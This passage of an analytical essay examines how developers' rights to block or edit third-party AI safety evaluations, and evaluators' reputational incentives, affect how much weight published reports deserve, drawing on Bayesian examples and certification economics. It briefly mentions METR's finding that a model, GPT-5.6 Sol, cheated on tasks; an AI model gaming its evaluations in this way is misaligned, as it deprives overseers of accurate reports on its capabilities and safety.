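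METR needs a lot of money to stay independent and do competent work. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore needs researchers who could otherwise work for the developers, and has to compete with them on hiring. With enough money from donors, it can also turn down an evaluation whose terms it dislikes and still pay its staff.

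Other evaluators reject this model. Apollo Research explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like other established ones. It refuses payment that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff off evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular finding, but Apollo still needs future contracts.

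METR has removed that need but still depends on developers for access. If a developer stopped giving it free usage, METR could perhaps use donations to pay for public models, but no donor could replace its access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

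## What blocking and editing do to the weight of a published report

Critics and defenders both expect readers to discount a vetted report, but neither group says by how much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the discount in a hypothetical case. In that case, blocking and editing have quite different effects on the weight of published reports, and even reports that nobody blocked or edited lose some weight.

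### A worked example

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a model is safe are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is not. A reader who sees a report should then calculate:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. A developer's rights to block or edit a report affect its weight only by changing this ratio.

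Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader thinks a new model is safe with probability 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. An evaluator runs a test that gives a favourable result for 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. It raises the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of 0.947. An unfavourable report has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, and lowers the probability to 0.333. (These numbers are not estimates for any real model, and real safety is not a simple yes or no.)

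The same example is easier to follow with 100 models, of which 80 are safe:

| | Safe models | Unsafe models | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 72 | 4 | 0.947 |
| Unfavourable report | 8 | 16 | 0.333 |

People who disagree about AI risk can still agree on the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at 0.2 should end at 0.529 after the same favourable report. That is a bigger move than the optimist's, but the two still have very different views of the model. Milgrom (1981) proved the general result in *Good News and Bad News*, showing that one piece of news is better than another for every possible starting belief exactly when its likelihood ratios are higher.

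In this example, an unfavourable report lowers the optimist's confidence by 0.467, while a favourable one raises it by only 0.147. The optimist would therefore learn the most from the reports the developer would most like to block.

### Blocking a single report

Now suppose the developer has a right to block reports and blocks every unfavourable one. Each model has only one evaluation, the evaluator is honest, and nobody edits the text.

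When a favourable report is published, the probability that the model is safe is still 0.947. The developer has hidden the 24 unfavourable reports, but 72 of the 76 favourable ones describe safe models. This holds even though the developer would have hidden an unfavourable report, because it would have published a favourable one whether the model was safe or not. Its decision to publish therefore adds no evidence beyond the report's text.

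The result would be the same if the developer also held back half of the favourable reports at random. Readers would then see reports on 36 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, the same proportion as before. Milgrom calls two signals equivalent if they have the same likelihood ratios, and equivalent signals lead a reader to the same conclusion whatever the reader believed beforehand.

Blocking changes what readers can infer from a missing report. If they know that an evaluation took place and that only a bad result would keep the report from appearing, they should treat its absence as an unfavourable report and lower their estimate to 0.333. If they don't know about the evaluation, their estimate will probably stay near 0.8. Blocking therefore harms people who want to know about the 24 models whose reports were blocked. It also misleads anyone who judges the whole industry by its published reports,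 since all of them are favourable even though nearly a quarter of the models did badly on the test.

Critics say that unfavourable reports may be missing. This is a good objection to the public record, but a weak one to a single honest report that readers know to be the only one. The right to block may also make a report less honest, because an evaluator that expects the developer to block a harsh draft may write a milder one, unless it fears for its reputation. The right to block would then work like a right to edit, even though the developer never changed the text.

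### One favourable report out of several

Developers often invite more than one evaluator. Suppose three evaluators test the same model for the same danger, their errors are independent, and the developer publishes one favourable report whenever it has at least one.

With three evaluations, a safe model's probability of earning at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. An unsafe model passes each evaluation a fifth of the time, so its probability is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4.5 to about 2.05, and a reader who sees the published report should put the probability that the model is safe at 0.891. With ten evaluations, that probability is 0.818, only slightly higher than before the reader saw the report.

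| Evaluations | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one favourable report | Probability of safety after the developer shows one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.947 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.917 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.891 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.856 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.818 |

These figures are for readers who know how many evaluations took place and that the developer shows only one report, but cannot tell how the others came out. Someone who wrongly thinks there was only one evaluation will stay at 0.947. Someone who knows that there were three, and that the developer would have published every favourable report, can infer that the two missing ones were unfavourable. Multiplying the starting odds by 4.5 and then twice by one eighth gives that reader a probability of 0.220. All three readers have the same report, and they cannot tell from its text which figure to use.

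Milgrom's paper models this kind of selection as a "persuasion game". A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission if the buyer buys more. He may conceal any of the data but not falsify it. In one version, he reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. The buyer expects this and assumes that whatever he withheld was unfavourable.

It is a strong assumption that the evaluators' errors are independent. Evaluators who share training and methods, as Kalkar and colleagues fear, will tend to miss the same problems. If the three evaluators always agreed, one favourable report would imply that the other two were also favourable, and it would still be worth 0.947. Selection would then do no harm, but only because the two extra evaluations would add no information. Real evaluators presumably fall somewhere between independent errors and complete agreement.

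Selection can be worse if each evaluator examines a different danger, because a model needs to pass on all of them. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives an example about land. A plot can support a multi-storey building only if it has no sinkholes and the soil is compact enough. The owner can secretly buy a report on either question and then hide it. If she shows buyers only a good sinkhole report, they may believe that she also bought the soil report and is hiding it because it is bad. The land is then worth nothing to them, however accurate the sinkhole report is. A favourable report on a model's biology capabilities deserves similar suspicion if readers know that the developer also commissioned a report on hacking that never appeared.

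### Editing the conclusions

Blocking some reports leaves the published ones as they were written, but editing gives some unsafe models favourable reports, which changes how strongly a favourable report supports the claim that a model is safe.

Suppose that developer review turns an unfavourable report into a favourable one a quarter of the time. Of the 24 unfavourable reports, 6 become favourable, 2 on safe models and 4 on unsafe ones. There are now favourable reports on 74 safe models and 8 unsafe ones, so the probability that a model with a favourable report is safe falls from 0.947 to 0.902, and the number of unsafe models with a favourable report doubles. If review changes half of the unfavourable reports, the probability is 0.864. If it changes all of them, every model gets a favourable report and the probability is 0.8, the same as without any report. Milgrom would call such a report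 neutral, because it is equally probable whether the model is safe or unsafe.

Readers cannot tell an edited report from one that was favourable all along, so they have to discount both. A developer that edits a few reports therefore reduces the value of the favourable reports it left alone, including those on its safest models. Blocking does not have this effect when each model has only one evaluation.

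An unfavourable report that survives review keeps its full weight. In the example, 18 unfavourable reports remain after a quarter have changed, 6 on safe models and 12 on unsafe ones, so the probability that the model is safe is still 0.333. METR's unflattering finding about how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated therefore deserves about as much weight as it would in an unvetted report, unless an earlier draft was harsher. METR's reassuring conclusion about Sol's capabilities could deserve less weight than it would in an unvetted report, depending on whether readers believe METR's independence note.

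A developer can also weaken a favourable report without editing it, by allowing too little time for the test. Suppose a rushed test clears half of the unsafe models instead of a fifth, but still clears 90% of the safe ones. The probability that a model with a favourable report is safe is then 0.878, lower than when review changed a quarter of the bad verdicts. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why editorial freedom is no substitute for a good test.

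Sellers may even prefer inaccurate tests. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) describes laboratory markets in which two sellers competed on price. Each could pay for a certificate, look at the result and decide whether to disclose it. Sellers earned more when the certificates were noisy than when they were accurate. The gain was modest when product quality ranged from 50 to 100, and sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100.

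Shapiro and Vu's explanation is that errors can make two similar products look different, which weakens price competition. In their theory, errors raise profits only if buyers are loss-averse, meaning they especially dislike getting less than they expected. With risk-neutral buyers, accurate certificates are always more profitable. Developers of similar models could have the same interest in weak tests, though the experiment is not evidence that any developer has acted on it.

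### Why silence might be bad news

If a bad report and a missing report both leave readers at 0.333, the developer gains nothing by blocking the bad report. Economists call a more general version of this argument unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains disclosure by sellers with an example about boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with the statement,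 so the seller does best by disclosing the exact number.

Grossman deliberately chose a hard case for his argument. His seller is a monopolist with no repeat customers and no reputation to protect, yet still cannot mislead rational buyers. Milgrom reached a similar result for a salesman. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything.

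This argument requires that the seller cannot lie, that disclosure and checking cost almost nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information. AI evaluation reports meet none of these conditions. If they did, developers would publish mediocre results to avoid suspicion of terrible ones. A right to block publication would then be almost harmless, and a law that forced developers to publish would add little to a law against lying.

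Grossman himself notes that a diamond's weight is easy to verify, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not, mainly because nobody has defined "best". "The model completed 40 of these 100 tasks" is like the diamond's weight, at least once other people have access to the model and the tasks, while "The model poses little risk" is closer to the doctor's claim. Unravelling might therefore push developers to publish scores, but it gives much less assurance about the judgments an evaluator bases on them.

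Disclosure can also be expensive for a developer, because a report may contain trade secrets. In the standard theory, firms with poor or middling news stay quiet when disclosure has a cost of this kind, since the higher price they would get by disclosing doesn't cover it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, argue that this result depends on readers understanding reports perfectly. If readers make mistakes, a firm with poor news may pass for a better one by publishing, whereas readers would take it for one of the worst if it stayed silent. In the paper's model, every firm discloses when the cost is small. When the cost is larger, there are generally two possible outcomes, one with much more disclosure than the other.

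Readers certainly misread AI evaluations, so trade secrets alone do not show that unravelling must fail. But Bertomeu and colleagues' main model still assumes that everyone knows the firm has something to disclose, and that is the most problematic assumption for AI reports.

### When readers don't know whether there is anything to publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors could not use, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One of his answers is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report, and investors cannot fully penalize silence without being unfair to managers who know nothing.

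The worked example shows how much innocent reasons for not publishing can hide a developer's blocking. Suppose readers know that an evaluation took place, but half of all evaluations go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as the evaluator running out of time or agreeing from the start to keep the work private. The developer also blocks every unfavourable report. Of the 100 models, 62 now have no published report. These include 38 with favourable results, of which 36 are safe, and all 24 with unfavourable results, of which 8 are safe. So 44 of the 62 are safe, and a model with no published report has a 0.710 probability of being safe.

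When a developer has a bad result, readers thus put its model at 0.333 if the developer publishes and at 0.710 if it blocks. This gives the developer a strong incentive to block, which it did not have when a bad result was the only reason for silence. Developers whose favourable reports went unpublished for innocent reasons are worse off, because readers also put their models at 0.710 when the evidence would support 0.947.

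The same arithmetic applies when readers do not know whether an evaluation took place. Suppose that evaluators test half of all models and that developers publish every favourable report and block the rest. When no report appears, the probability is again 0.710. If evaluators test only one model in ten, it is 0.788, so a developer that blocks a bad report loses almost nothing. If they test nine in ten, it is 0.481. A right to block therefore helps a developer most when outside evaluation is rare or secret.

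Haghpanah and colleagues give a starker example, in which only buyers' beliefs change. A plot of land is worth 1 if it is stable enough for a house and 0 if it is not, and everyone puts the probability that it is stable at 3/4. The owner can secretly buy a perfectly accurate report. If she shows buyers no report, they will pay nothing if they believe she bought one and 3/4 if they believe she did not.

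If buyers hold the second belief and expect no report, the owner can also exploit that by buying one in secret and showing it only if it is good. This raises the expected price by 3/16, so she has a reason to do it whenever the report costs less than that. A developer whose customers don't expect an outside evaluation has a similar reason to commission one quietly and announce it only if it goes well.

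Unravelling also fails in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, which studies people who are unsure both about the facts and about what the other party knows. The problem arises with witnesses as well as sellers. AI evaluators often leave the public with the same uncertainty, for respectable reasons. METR's confidentiality rules and the silent withdrawals it allowed in its pilot may be worth having, but they make it harder to treat a missing report as evidence against anyone.

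### How people read silence in practice

The reasoning so far applies to perfectly rational readers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether real people are perfectly rational. In their laboratory game, a sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, which let them check whether a mistaken action came from a mistaken belief.

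Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers should have expected this, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right.

A developer can benefit from this mistake even when everyone knows about the evaluation and there are no innocent reasons for silence. In the worked example, a rational reader who sees no report lowers their belief to 0.333. Suppose half of the readers do this and the other half treat silence as no news and stay at 0.8. The average belief is then 0.567, well above where an unfavourable report would have left it, so the developer does better by blocking the report.

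Regulators and journalists who read about AI for a living may be more careful than players in a laboratory experiment, but they get very little of the feedback that the players needed. Blocked reports are unlikely to come to light, so someone who read too little into silence would rarely discover the mistake.

### The facts a reader needs

Anyone who wants to weigh a favourable report needs to know how many evaluations took place. In the example, the same report is worth 0.947 if it was the only one and 0.220 if it was the only favourable one of three. The number of evaluations has to be public before the results are in, because a developer that announces evaluations only after seeing the results can leave the ones that went badly out of the count.

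OpenAI provided part of this by announcing its four embedded assessors in advance. If one of them never publishes, readers will know that a report is missing, but they will still need to know why. An evaluator that stopped because it ran out of staff should say so, since readers may otherwise reasonably assume that the developer blocked its findings.

Readers also need to know whether the developer can edit the conclusions, or can get the evaluator to soften them by threatening to block the report. A favourable report in the example is worth between 0.8 and 0.947, depending on how often conclusions are edited or softened, and nobody can work out how often that happens from the report itself. METR answered this question for Sol in its note, at least for readers who trust METR. But METR could speak only for its own report, not for any other evaluation of Sol that may have ended without a report.

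## When fear for its reputation keeps a certifier honest

METR told readers that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had to take its word for that. Defenders of vetted reports reply that METR has too much to lose from being caught misleading the public. Economists have modelled the same argument for rating agencies and other certifiers. They find that fear of exposure can keep a certifier honest, but usually only because buyers eventually learn the truth about what they bought, whereas readers of AI safety reports often never learn the truth.

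### Which claims anyone can check

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a chair, before they pay for it, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only afterwards. In 1973 Darby and Karni named a third kind, the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver whose mechanic replaced a part may never learn whether the old one was broken.

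Claims about an AI model can be of any of these kinds:

| Claim | How someone could show that it was false | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes 40 of these 100 public tasks | Run the tasks again on the released model | Search |
| The model makes programmers faster | Use it for a few months | Experience |
| The safeguards stop malicious hacking requests | Get past them | Experience, but quiet months prove little |
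| The developer's internal records show no serious misbehaviour | Read the records | Credence, for anyone outside |
| The yearly chance that the model causes a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 | Almost no way | Credence |

Even a benchmark score is easy to recheck only if the developer released the version the evaluator tested, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a claim about catastrophic risk was right. Suppose the true risk is either 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 100. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.995 at the lower risk and 0.951 at the higher, a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. An evaluator that understated the risk tenfold would probably still look right after five years.

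One report can contain all these kinds of claim, so an evaluator that wanted to please a developer at little risk would report the scores accurately and soften its overall judgment.

### How likely exposure has to be

Suppose an evaluator has found something unflattering. It can report the finding candidly, or it can shade the report by softening it in the developer's favour. Four quantities determine which pays better:

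- b is the evaluator's immediate gain from shading, such as a fee or a favour.
- V is the value of its future work.
- p is the chance that someone exposes the shading, which would end that work.
- q is the chance that a candid report costs the evaluator its access, which would also end the work.

A candid evaluator keeps its future work with probability 1 − q, so it can expect (1 − q)V. An evaluator that shades gains b at once and keeps its future work with probability 1 − p, so it can expect b + (1 − p)V. It stays honest if candour pays at least as well:

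(1 − q)V ≥ b + (1 − p)V

Cancelling V from both sides and rearranging gives the honesty condition:

b + qV ≤ pV

The left side is what the evaluator gains by shading its report, including the access it protects, and the right side is what it can expect to lose through exposure. Dividing by V shows that the chance of exposure must be at least q + b/V.

Take V = 9 and q = 0.2. If shading brings no immediate gain, exposure must be at least 20% likely to keep the evaluator honest. If shading brings a gain of 1, exposure must be about 31% likely. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a real AI evaluator, but varying them shows which ones matter most:

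| Case (V = 9 and q = 0.2 unless stated) | Lowest chance of exposure that keeps the evaluator honest |
|---|---|
| No immediate gain (b = 0) | 20% |
| No immediate gain, future work worth 18 | 20% |
| Gain of 1 (b = 1) | 31% |
| Gain of 1, future work worth 18 | 26% |
| The evaluator dislikes shading enough to give up 1 to avoid it (b = −1) | 9% |

When b is zero, the value of future work cancels out, because an evaluator risks losing the same work whether it is exposed for dishonesty or annoys the developer by being honest. Defenders therefore need to show that exposure is more likely than retaliation, and not only that an evaluator's reputation is valuable.

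METR probably faces a low q, at least with Anthropic, which kept giving it access after METR criticised its February risk report. A new evaluator still trying to win control of its own reports may face a higher q. METR also takes no payment for its evaluations, and its staff presumably care about getting the answer right, so its b may well be negative. With b at −1.8, the evaluator in the example would stay honest even if nobody could ever catch it. Its honesty would then depend on its character, which outsiders can observe much less easily than a contract or a funding source.

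The condition so far assumes that nobody wrongly accuses an honest evaluator. When METR halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, a suspicious reader could have taken the first figure for a favour to OpenAI. The risk of exposure deters shading only to the extent that the public can tell shading from honest error. If an honest evaluator has a 10% chance of losing its work to a mistaken accusation, honesty is worth less to it, and the thresholds rise from 20% and 31% to 30% and 41%.

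The evaluator may also have more at stake than its work with one developer. Call the value of everything else W, and suppose that exposure would destroy it but an annoyed developer could not touch it. The condition becomes:

b + qV ≤ p(V + W)

If three other developers each offer work worth 9 and b is zero, W is 27 and the necessary chance of exposure falls from 20% to 5%. Donors and governments can have the same effect. But if one harsh report makes all four developers equally wary, the evaluator risks all of its work either way, and the necessary chance of exposure returns to 20%.

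### When buyers always find out

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) makes one of the clearest arguments for trusting reputation to keep a certifier honest. In its model, a new producer arrives in each period with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers discover the quality only after using the product, so without a certifier they pay 1/2, the average quality. A certifier can test products honestly for a fee. It can also take a bribe to certify a product as perfect, but buyers will discover the lie and never trust it again.

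If testing costs nothing, an honest monopoly certifier earns the most by charging a fee of 1/4. Half of the producers then buy a certificate, giving the certifier an average profit of 1/8 per period. At that fee, a producer with a poor product would pay a bribe of up to 3/4 for a perfect certificate. If the certifier can keep the full bribe, it stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least 3/4 today, which is six times its average profit per period.

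Honesty is easiest to sustain at a somewhat higher fee, about 0.29. Only better products then get certificates, which raises the average quality and price of the uncertified ones, so their producers gain less from a false certificate and offer smaller bribes. Strausz concludes that honest certification may need to cost even more than a monopolist would otherwise charge.

Strausz's result is the honesty condition with p = 1 and q = 0, which reduces to b ≤ V. Part of his analysis fits a nonprofit evaluator well, because the certifier depends on future work and a bribe need not be cash. An auditor might receive lucrative consulting contracts, and an unpaid evaluator might receive deeper access to the next AI model. His assumption that buyers always detect a lie fits only claims that outsiders can check. His producers also leave the market after one sale, so they cannot punish a candid certifier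 later, whereas AI developers return with a new model every few months.

Strausz also finds that one large certifier can stay honest more easily than several small ones. It can take a bribe from only one producer at a time, but would lose everyone's business if buyers found out. Lo's *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* (2012) similarly finds that competition reduces the value of a good reputation without reducing the short-term gain from lying. In the running example, if a competitor took half of the evaluator's future work and the gain from shading stayed at 1, the chance of exposure needed to keep the evaluator honest would rise from 31% to 42%.

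In Strausz's model, high fees keep a certifier honest because it does not want to lose them. He warned that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting, might make capture more likely by reducing auditors' future earnings. METR's policy of refusing developers' money has a similar drawback, since METR has no fees to lose, but the policy still seems worthwhile.

Reputation may also be too weak to back some claims. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) studied 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. Sellers could describe a card's condition themselves, pay an independent company to grade it, or make no claim. Sellers with strong reputations tended to describe their own cards, while sellers of expensive cards tended to pay for grading.

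In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a seller's reputation works like collateral. The more a good card is worth, the more a seller gains by lying about a worthless one, but the loss of reputation is the same at any price. With the model's baseline numbers, a seller with the best possible reputation has no reason to lie if a good card is worth less than about 0.71. Above that value, some sellers of bad cards lie, and buyers can only partly trust sellers' claims.

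An AI evaluator does not share the developer's profit from a release, so it has less to gain than a dishonest card seller. But a developer with more money at stake can offer more favours or apply more pressure, while the evaluator has no more reputation to lose. Kido and Ohtsubo also assume that a bad card can never pass independent grading. Their results therefore help explain why people use third parties, but cannot show what keeps the third party honest.

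### A reputation for leniency

An evaluator has a reputation with developers as well as with the public. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, show that concern for its reputation can therefore lead a certifier to test less well. In their model, the certifier charges a fixed fee in advance, so it gains nothing immediately from a favourable verdict (b = 0 in the notation above).

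Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, because its approval is more convincing. Sellers of bad products want to pass as good ones, so they apply only if they have a reasonable chance of slipping through. Suppose certification costs 1 and a bad seller would gain 4 by passing. The seller will apply only if the chance of passing is above a quarter, so a certifier known to catch more than three quarters of bad products loses these customers. (This simple example ignores the greater value of approval from a strict certifier.)

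The certifier's profit is therefore highest when its reputation for accuracy is middling. It works harder if people think it is careless, but if they think it is very accurate, it may take less care so as to reassure future sellers of bad products. Bouvard and Levy's certifier cannot change a test result, but it can put less effort into the test. An AI evaluator could do the same by accepting five days when it needed twenty, or by not pressing for the raw reasoning, and still write a report in which every sentence is true.

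The fixed fee fits evaluators that refuse any payment tied to results, and it shows why refusing such payment is not a complete defence. Bouvard and Levy assume that sellers cannot sell anything without certification, which fits AI badly. Developers in the United States can release a model that nobody outside has tested. This probably weakens the pressure on evaluators to be accurate, because a developer with a safe model does not need the strictest evaluator to prove it. Bouvard and Levy also assume that sellers know their own quality, but developers may be unsure whether their models are safe, and one that wants to find out has good reason to hire a strict evaluator.

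Competition can make certifiers more accurate or more lenient in this model. If each seller can use only one certifier, certifiers compete for the good sellers, who prefer accuracy. If sellers can use several at once, the certifiers share the same customers, and each has more reason to be lenient to make up for the others' accuracy. OpenAI's practice of inviting several evaluators is closer to the second arrangement, though the evaluators often test for different dangers.

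Bouvard and Levy's certifier has a single, public reputation. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel 2015) models a rating agency with two reputations, one among investors for credibility and one among issuers of securities for leniency. Only the issuers learn how lenient the agency is. Frenkel finds that in markets with few issuers, agencies may inflate ratings to build both reputations. These conditions fit frontier AI, where a handful of developers negotiate confidentially with evaluators and see drafts that the public never will. An evaluator that gives way on a draft could therefore gain a reputation for leniency that only developers know about. However, Frenkel's agencies sell ratings, so the model would apply to an unpaid evaluator only if the evaluator wanted access as much as the agencies want customers.

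### Reputation that an agency can spend

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, give a reason not to rely too heavily on an evaluator's good record, which defenders often cite. In their model, a rating agency's concern for its reputation keeps it honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. The agency may thus spend years building trust through accurate ratings, then use that trust to collect fees for inflated ones.

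The condition about other income is encouraging for METR, whose donors resemble W in the extended honesty condition. An evaluator that depends mainly on contracts with developers has less of this protection. But donors keep an evaluator honest only if they would notice a shaded report and stop giving because of it. Donations from people who never check make an evaluator less dependent on developers without making shading any riskier.

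The agency's motive for exploiting its reputation applies much less to METR, which does not sell its evaluations and so cannot turn trust into fees. METR could still trade trust for access. A mild report from a well-known evaluator helps a developer more than the same report from an unknown one, so developers have more reason to court the most trusted evaluator. An honest record is evidence of an evaluator's character, but it also makes its next favourable report more valuable to a developer.

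### Developers who can shop for reports

Rating agencies traditionally let issuers see a rating before paying for it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this practice. In the model, an agency receives a signal about whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and it never wants to publish a bad one, so the agency earns a fee only for good ratings. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, but others trust whatever rating they see.

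The rating agency inflates its ratings if its fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. Investors can discover a lie only if the investment defaults. Suppose a bad investment has a 10% chance of default, the fee is 1 and the agency's future profits are worth 9. Ignoring errors in the agency's own signal, lying costs it 0.9 on average, which is less than the fee, so it lies. If an AI evaluator's lie could be exposed only by a catastrophe that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the evaluator's future work would have to be worth at least 1,000 times its immediate gain from lying to keep it honest, even if honesty carried no risk.

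Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. They admit that this is somewhat extreme, and it makes lying easier to detect than it is in reality. After an AI accident, an evaluator could say that it had followed its usual method within the time allowed, and often that would be true.

Unlike the agency, an unpaid evaluator has no fee that depends on publication. Bolton and colleagues find that paying the agency in advance would remove its reason to inflate ratings, and refusing payment should have much the same effect on an evaluator. But an evaluator that has to show donors what it achieved may still prefer a mild published report to a harsh one that the developer blocks, because publication rewards it somewhat as a fee would.

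Payment in advance does not stop issuers from shopping for good ratings, and neither does refusing payment. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one because issuers shop. A second rating could add information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley are much more optimistic about reputation and argue that it does keep ratings sound. They still find that information is distorted, because companies that buy ratings need not reveal them.

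The assumption that some investors take ratings at face value also fits AI reports, because people readily treat an evaluation as an audit. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose a lie. They also expect agencies to favour large and repeat customers, a group that includes every leading AI developer.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation depends partly on competition for analysts. METR already competes with developers for researchers. A report writer who hopes to work for a developer next year has less at stake in the evaluator's long-term reputation than the evaluator does, so the two may face different incentives.

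### Honest reports that reveal very little

An honest certifier can still tell buyers almost nothing. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies a certifier that chooses what to reveal about sellers who already know their own quality. He finds that, in a range of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

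Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and the certifier approves every product worth more than 0. Buyers will pay about 50 for an approved product and nothing for an unapproved one, so every seller whose product is worth more than 0 will pay almost 50 for approval. The certifier collects nearly all the value in the market without lying, and buyers learn hardly anything.

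Lizzeri's certifier commits to a rule about what it will reveal, and an evaluator can do something similar by publishing its methods and thresholds in advance. A finding that a model "does not cross the threshold" is the kind of minimal report his theory predicts. But the theory explains such reports by the certifier's profit motive, which does not fit an evaluator that charges nothing. Buyers also don't treat an AI model as worthless when no outsider has approved it, so developers have less reason to pay for a certificate that reveals almost nothing.

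The result also depends on the market. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Haghpanah and colleagues find a similar outcome with a single intermediary that sells evidence to a seller who initially knows no more than buyers. The intermediary earns the most by splitting the evidence into many small pieces. As the number of pieces grows, the seller buys them all and buyers learn the product's value.

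Vague reports can help keep a certifier honest. In *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), Pollrich and Wagner point out that nobody would bribe a certifier whose reports reveal nothing. They find that a certifier that cares enough about future profits can disclose everything and stay honest, while one that cares somewhat less may be able to stay honest only by giving less precise information.

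Readers of AI reports would be worse off with less detail, because they need it to check anything. METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon gave OpenAI more to object to than a single reassuring sentence would have, but they also gave other researchers more to test once they had access to the model.

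## How auditors, rating agencies and inspectors have behaved

Models of certification show when a checker would gain by slanting its findings, but not how often real checkers do so. Economists have tried to find out by comparing checkers' reports with independent measurements, market prices and later defaults. In most of these cases, the company under inspection chose and paid the checker. Several AI evaluators take no money from developers, so some of the results apply to them better than others.

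### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and had someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

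The regulator thought the audits were so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported some measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

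- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

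Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but 59% of the backcheck readings were over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously alike, with 73% of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking implausibly low.

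The new system got rid of most of the false reports. Across all pollutants, auditors working under it were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The paper's averages also allow a rough estimate of how much an auditor's word was worth as evidence:

| Per 100 readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to backchecks | 56 | 62 |
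| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85 | 67 |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant | at least 29 of 44 | at least 5 of 38 |
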